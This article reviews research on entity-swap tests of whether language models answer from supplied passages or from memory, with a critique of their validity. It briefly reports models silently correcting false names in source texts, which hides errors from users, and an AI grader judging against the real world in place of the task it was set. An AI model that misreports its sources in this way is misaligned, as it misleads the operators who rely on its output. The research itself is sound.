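# Validity of entity-swap tests of context faithfulness in language models

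## What an entity-swap test is and what it is meant to show

An entity-swap test checks whether a language model answers a question from the text supplied with it or from what the model learned in training. The tester takes a question and a passage containing its answer, replaces every mention of the answer in the passage with another name, and asks the question again. The model passes if it gives the new name and fails if it gives the old one. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) built an automated framework for making such items. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) listed entity substitution as the most popular way to test models on conflicting knowledge. The method is still in use. In *FIDES*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran 8,000 swapped items to compare methods of making models answer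 from their documents.

Researchers usually read the scores as a measure of context faithfulness, the tendency to answer from the supplied text even when it contradicts what the model learned in training. The scores may not measure this, because a model can pick a conspicuous name out of a passage without following the passage, and a swap can leave a text that makes no sense.

### Two places an answer can come from

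A language model can draw on two sources to answer a question. The first is parametric knowledge, the facts encoded in its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A chatbot can use this knowledge to name the capital of France without being given a document. The second is the context, the passage or document included in the prompt with the question. The context can contain information that was not in the model's training data, such as this morning's news or a company's leave policy.

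Language models that rely only on parametric knowledge, which is what they learned in training, struggle with facts that change quickly and tend to invent answers about obscure ones, as Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) explain in *To Copy or Not to Copy*. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) addresses this by searching the web or a private collection and putting the results into the prompt for the model to answer from. This works only if the model uses the documents. If a shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14 and the model still answers 30, the search has not helped, and a customer who checks the answer against the retrieved policy will not find it there.

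A model need not always side with the document, since retrieved pages can be wrong. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) describes the question of when context should override memory as underexplored. But when an operator has chosen the documents and wants answers from them, it is a problem if the model quietly answers from memory instead. Entity-swap tests are meant to detect this problem.

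### Germany, Taiwan and the argument from conflict

Longpre and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about whom the United States fought in World War I. The original passage says the United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917, and the model answers "Germany". The swap replaces "Germany" with "Taiwan" and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, including the date, but the model still answers "Germany".

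Here, Germany is the original answer and Taiwan is the substitute answer. Anything else the model might answer, such as France, is an "other" answer. The edited text is the swapped passage. It creates a knowledge conflict, in which the context and the model's parametric knowledge support different answers.

Entity-swap tests alter the passage because a correct answer to the original doesn't show whether the model used it. A model that answers Germany may have taken the answer from the passage or from memory. Any ordinary test of question answering has this weakness wherever the model already knows the facts. After the swap, the passage supports Taiwan and the model's memory supports Germany, so the answer shows which one the model relied on. The tester also supplies the passage directly, so a wrong answer can't be the result of a failed search. Yu and colleagues therefore conclude that any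 drop in accuracy under conflict "reflects a decoder-side faithfulness failure", meaning a failure of the model rather than the search.

The argument holds only if the model can give the original answer without the passage. Longpre and colleagues kept only the items that a model answered correctly before the swap, but the model was given the original passage, so it may have taken the answer from there. Lai and Huang (2026) avoid this problem in *FutureBench*, a set of questions about dated news events, by first asking each question without a passage. Of 1,825 questions about events from before the models' training cutoffs, GPT-5.1 answered 1,422 correctly and DeepSeek-V3 answered 749. For the remaining questions, there is no evidence of stored knowledge that a false passage could contradict.

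In 2021, Longpre and colleagues tested T5, a text-generating model from Google, after further training on one of two question sets. The version trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time, and it gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases. The version trained on news questions gave the original answer in up to 75% of cases. If the first version gave the substitute answer about half the time and the original at most a fifth of the time, then roughly 30% of its answers were neither. These results are old, but such answers still matter because the usual summary figure, the memorization ratio, leaves them out.

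### What a conflict cannot separate

The Taiwan sentence contains two countries, a date and the name of a war, and the question already mentions the United States and the war. A rule that outputs whichever country the question leaves out will therefore answer "Taiwan" regardless of who declared war on whom.

| How the answer comes about | Original passage | Swapped passage |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling it and ignoring the passage | Germany | Germany |
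| Reading who declared war on whom | Germany | Taiwan |
| Copying the prominent name that the question lacks | Germany | Taiwan |
| Guessing by type: the question wants a country, and the United States is taken | Germany | Taiwan |

The conflict separates the first row from the other three. It does nothing to separate those three from one another.

Machine-learning researchers call rules like the last two shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on a standard test but fails when conditions change. It describes rats that appeared to run a maze by telling subtle shades of colour apart, despite their poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. At least three rules solved the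 task: going by the object's shape, the number of white pixels, or the object's position. More pictures of the same kind could never show which rule the network had learned, but pictures with the objects moved showed that it was using position. The equivalent for entity swaps is a contrast set, a group of slightly different items on which reading and copying lead to different answers.

Whether an entity-swap test measures context faithfulness is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test score reflects the property it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for things like personality, which nobody can observe directly, and the same is true of a model's disposition to follow documents. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence for the validity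 of their benchmark. They advise test builders to measure the phenomenon and nothing else, and to check whether failures have causes other than a lack of it. An entity-swap test therefore needs evidence that passes reflect context faithfulness and that failures reflect a lack of it.

### Rival explanations of a pass

When a model answers with the swapped-in name, the hoped-for explanation is reading, in which the model works out what the passage asserts and answers accordingly. The main rival explanation is copying, in which the model repeats a name because it stands out, whether or not the passage makes it the answer.

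A model can take all its answers from the context and still misunderstand it. Longpre and colleagues tested an extractive reader, which can only return a stretch of the passage. Once the swap removes the original answer from the passage, the reader cannot give it, so its measured reliance on memory was negligible. Yet on questions it had answered correctly before the swap, it gave an answer other than the substitute at least 15% of the time, and 27% of the time on news questions. Of 40 such answers the researchers examined, 65% were unrelated pieces of the passage.

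Work on the internals of older models supports the same conclusion. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) reports that, for its capital-city conflicts, the task "boils down to whether the model copies information" from the prompt. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025), Campregher, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B prompts that stated that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, then began the same sentence again for the model to finish. Certain attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another, push such a model back towards the remembered fact. Campregher and colleagues found that these heads reduce copying in general, since they also suppress a true statement when the prompt contains one. Whether the model repeated "Indonesian" therefore seems to have depended on how strongly it was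 copying, not on any assessment of the claim. Both models are small and old, and a prompt that repeats its own sentence encourages copying far more than ordinary prose does.

Newer experiments by Farahani and colleagues complicate this account. They placed the same wrong name in two kinds of sentence. In one example, Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, is described as being in the Americas. In the other, the Americas are described as a popular source of heirloom seeds. Only the first sentence answers a question about the ridge. On the items selected for the evaluation, models of one to two billion parameters tended to ignore the wrong name when it appeared in an irrelevant sentence. A small intervention on the models' internal activations was enough to make them copy it anyway. Getting them to recall the true fact despite a relevant sentence took an intervention ten times as strong.

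Copying a name also depends partly on reading the context. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B trivial questions, such as the name of a friend whom the prompt had just called Einstein. When they stopped the surrounding words from drawing on the name, the model often lost the exact wording, for example answering "George" instead of "Orwell". Copying is still a much simpler task than working out which of several names answers a question.

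A third way for a model to pass is to guess from the type of answer the question needs. If the question is "how many" and the passage has only one number, the model can safely guess that number. Memory can also help it guess. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that 2–15% of answers still came from memory after the swap was applied to every document. The authors suspected that the model was using its knowledge of which candidate was more reasonable "even when behaving as a copying model".

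Current models often answer even when a passage doesn't contain the answer, and this tendency makes copying and guessing more likely. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) removed the key information from passages and counted how often 39 models answered when they should have declined. Gemma-4-31B answered 23% of the time on average, and Qwen3.6-27B, when set to reason before answering, did so 57% of the time. Entity-swap tests can't detect this tendency because their passages always contain an answer.

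### Rival explanations of a failure

A model that answers Germany may have ignored the passage, which is the failure the test is meant to detect and which certainly happens. But the model may instead have processed the passage correctly and given it little weight because its content looks false. This can be called distrust, without implying that the model has feelings. The Taiwan item gives ample grounds for distrust, because in 1917 Taiwan was a colony of Japan, which was itself at war with Germany. Longpre and colleagues concede that a model "may have good reason to doubt" the text in their most absurd swaps, such as one that has the United Nations guarding the gates of heaven.

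The best recent evidence that models reject false answers because they distrust the passage comes from Lai and Huang. They told models to use both the passage and their own knowledge, and to settle conflicts by what they believed correct. GPT-5.1 adopted the passage's false answer 42.7% of the time for events before its training cutoff, and 92.0% of the time for later events, about which it had almost no knowledge. This comparison is loose because the two sets of events involve different questions. A tighter comparison keeps the questions and passages fixed and changes the instruction. On the earlier events, o4-mini adopted 33.9% of the false answers under the original instruction, and 87.0% when told to check the passage and then answer from it or abstain. The model could evidently extract the false answers in both runs. A tester who scored the first run as an entity-swap test would have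 counted most of the items as failures, although the model was following the prompt. Clumsy editing does not explain the result either, since 96.8% of the false passages were written from scratch as fluent text.

Swapped passages are often less fluent, and can become too incoherent to have a clear answer. One swapped passage in Longpre and colleagues' study has "1000 sq metres farmers" in the United States alongside 757,900 agricultural workers. Asked how many farmers there are, the model answered 757,900, which is hard to count as an error. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* cites a finding that substitution can damage a passage's grammar and so lower performance in general. According to *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (2024), Xie and colleagues argued in 2023 that models do not trust entity-swapped evidence, possibly because it is incoherent.

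Lastly, the model may try to use the passage but misread it. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced all the people, places, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia excerpts with invented ones, following rules that kept each text consistent, and people checked the results. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, all scored lower on reasoning questions whose answers had changed, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. If memory were overriding the text, the wrong answers should have been the original ones, but only 1.0–3.2% of them were, and at most 1% on questions that only required finding a stated fact. The design probably understates recall, because a question about an invented space programme gives a model little cue to recall Apollo, whereas the Taiwan question still names the United States and World War I. Even so, unfamiliar names alone can lower a model's accuracy without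 the model giving the remembered answer, so a fall in accuracy after a swap is weak evidence that the model answered from memory.

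## Deciding what counts as a faithful answer

An entity-swap test counts the substitute answer as correct and the original answer as wrong, even though the substitute is usually false and the original is true. This scoring assumes a norm for what a model should do when a passage contradicts what it learned in training. Researchers use at least four such norms, and many test prompts don't specify which one applies.

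### Four norms for one halftime show

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, swapped the performer in a passage about the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show, which Lady Gaga headlined. In the edited passage, Bosco headlines the show and performs a medley of her songs, including some from her latest album, *Joanne*. The swap left the album title unchanged, although *Joanne* is a Lady Gaga album. The question asks who performed the show.

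| Norm | Right response | Usual mark |
|---|---|---|
| Passage only: answer only from the passage | Bosco | Pass |
| Default trust: prefer the passage unless there is reason to distrust it | Lady Gaga, if the model recognises *Joanne* as her album; otherwise Bosco | Fail or pass |
| Report both: point out the disagreement | The passage names Bosco, but the performer was Lady Gaga | Depends on the scoring rule |
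| Truth: give the true answer | Lady Gaga | Fail |

Only the passage-only norm produces the answer key that entity-swap tests use. Default trust doesn't produce one key for all models, because the right answer depends on what each model knows. Applying it also requires deciding whether a confident memory is a reason to distrust the passage. If it is, default trust gives nearly the same answers as the truth norm on an entity-swap test, because a careful tester keeps only the questions the model can already answer.

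The norms mostly require the same answer when the document is true. For the shop that cut its refund period to 14 days, 14 is the right answer under the passage-only, default-trust and truth norms. But a swap nearly always makes the passage false, so the test consists almost entirely of cases where the norms require different answers.

### How the prompt sets the norm

A prompt with only a passage and a question leaves it unclear whether the model should answer from the passage or from its own knowledge. Zhou and colleagues compared this kind of prompt with more explicit ones. They swapped entities in passages from Natural Questions and kept the questions that the model answered correctly without a passage. Their main model was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation. One prompt added "based on the given text" to the question, and another began with an instruction to use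 the passage. A third presented the passage as a quotation from a man called Bob and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion".

The memorization ratio (original answers as a share of original and substitute answers combined) was 35.2% with the bare prompt. The added phrase lowered it to 16.6%, the instruction to 17.7%, and the opinion wording to 11.0%. Combining the opinion wording with the instruction lowered it to 9.1%, and including up to 16 worked examples with swapped passages as well lowered it to 3.0%. Worked examples with unaltered passages raised the ratio under the bare prompt to 53.3%. The passage and the model's memory tend to agree in such examples, so they don't show which of the two to use.

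Zhou and colleagues describe these changes as gains in faithfulness, but the opinion wording also changes the question. The model is now asked who performed the show in Bob's opinion, so "Bosco" is the right answer even under the truth norm, although Lady Gaga was the actual performer. More than two-thirds of the measured reliance on memory disappeared once the wording removed the ambiguity. The remaining 11.0% is harder to explain as a result of ambiguity.

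Newer models respond to the instruction even more strongly. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models 100 questions, each with one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. When the prompt said to answer only from the document, every model gave the false answer almost every time. Another prompt told the models to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. GPT-5.5 then gave the false answer 6.1% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 7.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11.8%, Llama 4 Maverick 50.6% and DeepSeek V3 70.8%. Ignorance explains some of the high figures, since DeepSeek V3 could answer only 39.6% of a larger set of these questions unaided. It can't explain all of them, because Gemini could answer only 46.2% of that set, yet it gave the false answer far less often than DeepSeek.

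With no instruction, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98.4% of the time. The rate fell to 84.0% when the model had answered the question earlier in the conversation and was then told that a new source disagreed.

### When the passage has no answer

The four norms concern passages that answer the question, but search engines also return passages that don't. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, proposed a pair of requirements to cover both cases. A model should follow relevant context, which they call controllability, and ignore irrelevant context, which they call robustness. Write M(q) for the original model's answer to a question q without a passage, and M′(c + q) for the retrained model's answer with a context c:

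- If c is relevant, M′(c + q) should be the answer that c supports.
- If c is irrelevant, M′(c + q) should be M(q).

Under their definition, a context is relevant only if it logically entails an answer to the question, not if it is merely on the same topic. One of their items concerns a 1991 meeting in Hungary that dissolved the Warsaw Pact. After the swap, the passage places the meeting in Russia, which entails the answer "Russia", so the passage is relevant and "Russia" is the right answer. Since the definition ignores whether the passage is true, the pair reduces to the passage-only norm whenever a passage contradicts the model's memory.

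The pair also penalizes careless copying. Li, Rawat and colleagues asked how British art has survived in Normandy, and supplied a passage about how Norman art has survived in Britain. Several models answered "stonework or metalwork", which is how the passage describes the surviving Norman art. A model that copies in this way could do well on swapped passages but would still fail the robustness half.

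To train for both controllability and robustness, Li, Rawat and colleagues mixed swapped passages, labelled with the substitute answer, and irrelevant passages, labelled with the model's unaided answer. For the largest version of Google's PaLM, controllability was 24 times higher than after ordinary fine-tuning on noisy data, and robustness was six times higher. The first ratio reflects a low baseline as much as the method's effect. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the ordinary version can have followed the swapped passage at most about 4% of the time.

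Some researchers don't accept the second requirement. Zhou and colleagues give the example of asking whether Bill Gates founded Microsoft when the passage says only that he was born in Seattle. They count "I don't know" as correct and "yes" as a failure. Under Li, Rawat and colleagues' rule, a model that knows the answer should say "yes". Zhang and colleagues (2026) also favour abstention. They pair passages that contain enough information with passages that don't, and their training results show why both passages should go with the same question. When sufficient and insufficient passages came from different question sets, models could learn to recognise the set instead of checking the passage, and one model's over-abstention rate reached 95.6% on one set.

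### The same conflict in different tasks

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) held the conflict fixed and varied the task. They began with questions that have two or more defensible answers and kept those where a model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. In the three main conditions, the model then saw a passage that agreed with its answer, one that plausibly contradicted it, or one that GPT-4o had rewritten to contradict it implausibly. A fourth type of passage added an explanation to the plausible contradiction.

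One question asks for the most common occupation in a village called Kodimunai. Suppose a model's own answer is fishing, but the passage says many residents work in fields such as IT, medicine and engineering. The model should choose the IT option when the task is to use only the passage, fishing when the task is to use only its own knowledge, and both when the task is to combine the two. Another task simulates retrieval by supplying both passages, and the model should again list both answers. The simplest task is to copy out the sentence that answers the question.

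Conflict made little difference to copying, but it hurt performance on the tasks that needed knowledge. These are the percentages of exactly right choices for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model:

| Task | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Plausible, with explanation | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage only | 87.4 | 70.2 | 85.5 | 41.6 |
| Own knowledge only | 76.7 | 25.7 | 4.1 | 48.4 |
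| Combine both | 84.3 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 6.8 |

Adding an explanation raised accuracy by 15 points on the passage-only task and lowered it by 22 points on the own-knowledge task. A change that makes a model rely more on the passage can therefore raise or lower its score, depending on the norm. The report-both norm was the hardest to satisfy. Even when given two conflicting passages and asked to include contradictory answers, the five open models listed exactly the right answers at most about one time in seven.

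GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the study, had similar trouble. Its accuracy on own-knowledge tasks was 89.2% when the passage agreed with it, 33.7% after a plausible contradiction and 71.8% after an implausible one. On passage-only tasks, it scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with agreeing ones. Jeripity Venkata, by contrast, found near-perfect obedience in GPT-5.5. The materials probably account for much of the difference, since a single blunt sentence about a film's director is easier to follow than a strange passage on a disputed question. The 33.7% is also weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because the plausible passages came from existing datasets of real disagreements, and a model may reasonably change its answer to such a question when a passage contradicts it.

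The same problem affects models that grade answers. Sun and colleagues had people and GPT-4o grade 50 free-text responses against an answer key. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the people and 0.90 between the people themselves. In one case, the passage said that toothache is treatable at home and recommended motor oil and sandpaper. The key was "yes", and the response said yes and repeated the passage's remedies. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous, so it judged the response against the real world, although the test was only of faithfulness to the passage. Fifty responses are too few to measure the size of this bias, but the example shows how it arises.

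A later experiment suggests that the choice of grader can create much of an apparent effect. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, asked nine open models to turn true and false facts into sentences, and had other models rate the results for faithfulness from 1 to 5. With Kimi K3 as the grader, sentences based on false facts scored 0.049 points lower than those based on true facts. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which agreed much less well with human ratings, the gap was 0.177 points. Telling the models to treat the facts as authoritative changed almost nothing, perhaps because a request to put given data into words already implies that the model should follow the data. The Czech and Slovak facts were also obscure. Even the best model classified them as true, false or fictional with only 54% accuracy, so the models often had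 little memory for the data to contradict.

### Correcting a source without saying so

Suppose a teacher asks a model to summarise a student's essay that calls Confucius an American philosopher of the Civil War period. A summary that calls him Chinese is true, but it hides the mistake from the teacher, who needs to see it. In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this a harmful factuality hallucination, meaning that the output replaces a false name in the source with the true one.

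Names in 1,000 Wikipedia texts were replaced in two ways. In the first, GPT-4o proposed a different name of the same type. The second added random noise to a name's numerical representation and substituted the nearest single word in a model's vocabulary. Eight models then summarised the texts, rephrased them or answered questions about them.

In the summaries, silent corrections made up 1.5–3.5% of cases with GPT-4o's substitutes and 1.9–7.7% with the noise-based ones. These rates look low partly because 67–85% of cases mentioned neither name, as expected in summaries. Among GPT-4o's summaries that contained just one of the two names, the true name appeared in about 10% of cases with GPT-4o's substitutes and 33% with the noise-based ones. The gap may partly arise because the noise method can replace a full name with one odd word, which prompts the model to correct it. Both names appeared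 in at most 1.6% of cases, so the models very rarely reported a disagreement.

Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models correct substitutions more often. With the noise-based substitutes, GPT-4o corrected 5.4% of cases and GPT-4o-mini 2.8%, and Llama's 8-billion-parameter model corrected 4.8% and its 1-billion-parameter model 1.9%. This fits the idea that a model must know a fact before it can restore it. But the effect of size seems inconsistent. The small reasoning model o4-mini had the highest rate under both methods, and with GPT-4o's substitutes the Llama models differed by less than half a percentage point.

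The original prompt said only to summarise the text. When Li, Zhang and colleagues added an instruction to use the given text and not the model's internal knowledge, the rate of corrections on the noise-based texts roughly halved for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, falling from over 5% to below 2.5% for GPT-4.1. About half of the corrections therefore came from not telling the models to rely only on the text. The rest occurred despite that instruction, so they count as failures to follow it.

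### Stubbornness or good sense

Some researchers treat resistance to a false passage as a defect regardless of the prompt. *Context-DPO* (2024) trains models on pairs of responses to false passages, labelling the response that follows the passage "faithful" and the factually true one "stubborn". The best argument for this view is that a model often can't tell whether a passage is false or its own memory is outdated. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a passage that named Elon Musk as the chief executive of Twitter, and it answered "Jack Dorsey", who held the job when its training data ended. To the model, that case may look the same as the Bosco one. An operator who has chosen the documents also needs to know what is in them, including any mistakes.

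Others consider a model that repeats whatever it reads a liability. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) proposes "situated faithfulness", in which a model's trust in a passage depends on its confidence in its own answer. The overall score covers accuracy with both correct and wrong passages, so "Lady Gaga" would earn credit. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) argue that the right policy depends on how often a deployment's documents are correct. They cite the search engine that, in 2024, repeated a forum joke and told people to put glue in pizza sauce. Zhou and colleagues themselves acknowledge that their work assumes a reliable context.

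An entity-swap test can't settle this dispute, because a model that ignores every passage and a model that rejects only false ones get the same low score. Defending a low score as good sense requires evidence that the model still accepts true corrections, or at least that it resists most on the questions it knows best. There is a little evidence for the second. When Jeripity Venkata reminded Llama 4 Maverick of its earlier answer and then showed it a false sentence, the model adopted the falsehood 83.0% of the time if its earlier answer had been wrong and 56.6% if that answer had been right. GPT-5.5 did so about 98% of the time in both cases, so in that setting it was no more resistant when its earlier answer had been right.

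If the prompt includes an instruction to answer from the passage even where the passage seems wrong, both camps should count "Lady Gaga" as a failure. The test then measures whether the model follows that instruction, but an operator may also want to know what the model does without it. A tester can run the same items with and without the instruction. Failures that disappear when the instruction is included probably came from the choice of norm, and those that remain need another explanation.

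## Making the swapped passages, and the errors this introduces

Writing thousands of swapped passages by hand is impractical, so a program makes the edits. It replaces strings without checking what the sentences mean, so some of the edited passages don't support the answer the test counts as correct. A model that reads such a passage carefully will fail the item.

### The swap, step by step

The method of Longpre and colleagues comes down to five steps:

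1. Find the items whose answer is a named entity. spaCy, an open-source program for analysing text, labels answers as people, dates, numbers, organisations or locations, and links them to their entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Items whose answers get none of these labels drop out.
2. Choose a substitute according to a fixed policy.
3. Replace every mention of the old answer in the passage.
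4. Make the substitute the new correct answer.
5. Filter the items. Longpre and colleagues kept those that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and later testers have added checks on the edited text.

One question asks whom you meet at the gates of heaven. The passage describes gates guarded by Saint Peter, the keeper of the keys to the kingdom. If the program draws Mary Quant, the British fashion designer, as the replacement, she guards the gates in the new passage and becomes the correct answer. Because the program changes only the name, she also becomes the keeper of the keys, a role that Christian tradition gives to Peter.

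Later papers, including *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025), used NQ-Swap, a set of Natural Questions items made this way.

### Choosing the substitute

Longpre and colleagues defined four policies for the second step. The alias policy uses another name for the same entity from Wikidata. The corpus policy, also called same-type substitution, uses an answer with the same type label from another question in the dataset. The popularity policy uses a Wikidata entity of the same type whose Wikipedia page gets a chosen number of monthly views. The type-swap policy uses an answer with a different type label to produce nonsense on purpose.

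The researchers then graded 80 to 100 Natural Questions items for each policy. For fluency, the grader judged whether the substitute fit the passage grammatically. For correctness, the grader read the question and the edited passage, then highlighted the answer in the passage. The item passed if the highlighted words matched the substitute.

| Policy | Who guards the gates of heaven | Fluency (%) | Correctness (%) |
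|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Saint Peter | 98 | 91 |
| Alias | Simon Peter | 86 | 80 |
| Same type (corpus) | Mary Quant | 84 | 82 |
| Popularity | John Wayne | 98 | 87 |
| Type swap | The United Nations | 16 | Not graded |

Fluency here covers only grammar, so a passage that places Mary Quant at the gates of heaven would count as fluent. The researchers didn't grade type swaps for correctness because a nonsensical passage has no well-defined right answer.

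An alias swap leaves the facts unchanged, so a perfect one would score as well as the unedited passage. Yet the alias items scored 11 points lower on correctness, no better than the same-type items. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from find-and-replace itself rather than from the new text being false. The popularity policy did better, perhaps because Longpre and colleagues used it only with people in their experiments, and people's names are easier to swap than numbers or places.

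The policy can also change how often a model passes. In the popularity experiment, T5 gave the substitute more often when that person was famous than when they were obscure, at least on questions whose answers had appeared in its training data. The same model could therefore appear more faithful on the same questions if the tester chose famous substitutes rather than obscure ones.

### The highest score a careful reader could get

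A model that read exactly as the graders did would give the substitute on 82% of same-type swaps, and the test would count the other 18% as failures. A model that scores 75% would therefore be 7 points below the score for careful reading, although it is 25 points below a perfect score.

The filter in the fifth step raises this ceiling. The graders' answers differed from the official ones on 9% of the unedited items. The filter should remove many of these items, because a model rarely gives the official answer when the passage doesn't support it. If the filter removed all of them, and no swap would have fixed any of them, the ceiling would be 82/91, or about 90%.

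Both figures are rough. With 80 to 100 items, sampling error alone is about eight points either way on the 82%. The nine-point gap between swapped and unedited items could be chance if the two samples were independent. Some disagreements may be only about how many words to highlight. On the other hand, the graders were the researchers who designed the swaps, so they may have spotted the inserted name more easily than an outsider would.

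This ceiling doesn't apply to a model that copies, because the inserted name matches the answer key even where the swap has made the passage ambiguous. A score well above the ceiling is therefore a reason to suspect copying. After the training described in *Context-DPO*, Llama3-8B gave the substitute in 98.4% of its responses to Natural Questions items edited by Longpre and colleagues' method. The comparison with the graders is loose, because the scoring accepted long responses that could match both answers. Still, better reading alone seems unlikely to explain a score so far above that of the people who made the items.

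### Changing the fact before writing the text

Other datasets start from a fact triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Kyiv, continent, Europe). The tester changes the object before producing the text, so in principle the text contains no trace of the old answer.

CounterFact, the dataset introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), swaps entities in single sentences. Its makers built it to test methods for editing facts in a model's weights, but its false sentences can also be used as context in a prompt. Each record begins with a triple (subject, relation, object) from ParaRel, a collection of facts with hand-written sentence templates. A program replaces the object with one from another triple with the same relation and fills in the template, which in one record produces a sentence placing Liberty Island in Scotland.

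Matching by relation is more precise than matching by spaCy's labels. It replaces one sport with another, whereas the label "person" allows a fashion designer to replace a saint. Longpre and colleagues named finer answer types as a promising way to improve their swaps. A single sentence also has no surrounding passage to contradict the swapped answer, but it gives the model very little to read.

Templates also cause errors. In another CounterFact record, Frank Jakobsen plays "pastoral". The Wikidata entry refers to pastoral music, but the sentence doesn't make this clear, and GPT-2 XL produced text about pastoral landscapes after being edited with two of the methods.

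*A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023), which introduced a dataset called Fakepedia, also starts from ParaRel but selects its triples more strictly. From 27,610 triples, the researchers kept those for which GPT2-XL, an early OpenAI model, ranked the true object first. For each, they sampled four replacements from the same Wikidata category and chose the false triples that GPT2-XL rated least likely, which left 21,308. This makes it hard for the model to produce the substitute from a vague memory, so a substitute answer is good evidence that it used the context. But the least likely replacement will often also be the least believable, which gives a model more reason to reject the context.

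The passages in ConFiQA, the benchmark in *Context-DPO*, were made by find-and-replace. Its makers collected 30,295 Wikidata triples about popular entities, covering 41 relations, and replaced objects with others of the same type. They had ChatGPT-4 write a description of about 100 words from the true triple, then replaced the old object in the text with the new one, because they feared that a model asked to write from a false fact would leave it out or contradict it.

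The benchmark has three parts of 6,000 items each. Questions in the first part depend on a single false fact. For example, the passage says Kyiv is in South America, and the question is which continent Kyiv is in. Questions in the second part require two to four facts, one of them false. For example, if the passage says the film *Gully Boy* comes from the United States instead of India, the currency of its country of origin becomes the dollar. In the third part, every fact in the chain is false.

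Refusal and contradiction may be less of an obstacle to writing from false facts than feared, even when generating tens of thousands of passages. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) used GPT-4o to invent false answers and then write reference texts to support them. A fresh GPT-4o chat checked that each text fitted its answer. The pass rate was 95.5% for true-or-false items and 97.9% for the rest, which left about 29,000 items at a total cost of $77.83. These rates don't count the items that GPT-4o refused to write, and GPT-4o was checking its own work.

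A swapped passage differs from the original only in the name, so a change in the model's answer must come from the swap. A newly written passage gives the tester less control because it can also differ in length, style and detail, any of which might affect the answer.

### Traces of the old answer

Find-and-replace removes the old answer only in the forms it searches for. ConFiQA's rules cover all the aliases and inflected forms of a name, yet its published examples still contain traces of the old answer. One passage says that Dan Romer composed the score of *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, then twice credits the music to "Williams". Llama2-7B answered "John Williams", and *Context-DPO* presents this as a stubborn response. The model may have recalled the composer from memory, but it may equally have taken the surname from the passage and supplied the first name.

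NQ-Swap has the same fault, and researchers were still finding it in late 2026. The audit in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) found passages that still contained words from the original answer, such as surnames. The researchers added a filter for leftover words and replaced 39 questions, after which the filter detected no more.

Swapping numbers can leave traces too. In one item from DisentQA, another dataset of false passages, the answer according to the passage is 2, but the text still mentions "23 chromosomes". Simhi, who used the dataset, conceded in an online discussion that this could mislead, but argued that the whole passage makes the intended answer clear. That may be true of this item, but the passage now contradicts itself, so the model has to resolve a conflict within the text as well as one between the text and its memory.

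The program misses pronouns and abbreviations in the same way. When it replaces a woman's name with a man's, "she" and "her" remain unless it also identifies which words refer to whom. If a passage gives an organisation's full name once and then uses its initials, the program replaces only the full name.

A filter for leftover words can't find facts that identify the old answer without naming it. In ConFiQA's passage about the video game *God of War Ragnarök*, the United Kingdom is the substitute country of origin. The passage names Sony Santa Monica Studio as the developer and mentions the United Kingdom only as the game's setting. Llama2-7B answered that the game came from the United States, specifically California, where the studio is. This is a reasonable inference from the passage and some geography, but it counts as stubborn.

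In another ConFiQA item, the edit makes the question invalid. The passage calls Angela Merkel "the current UNICEF Goodwill Ambassador (CDU)", and the next sentence begins "As the leader of the CDU". The question asks what position she held in the CDU, her political party. Mistral-7B answered that she was its leader, as the passage says. *Context-DPO* marks this response as stubborn and "UNICEF Goodwill Ambassador" as faithful.

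In at least three of the eight case studies that *Context-DPO* prints, the supposedly stubborn answer has support in the passage. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate what their training changes, so we can't use them to estimate an error rate for all 18,000 items. But each such item makes a defensible reading look like reliance on memory, which raises the memorization ratio.

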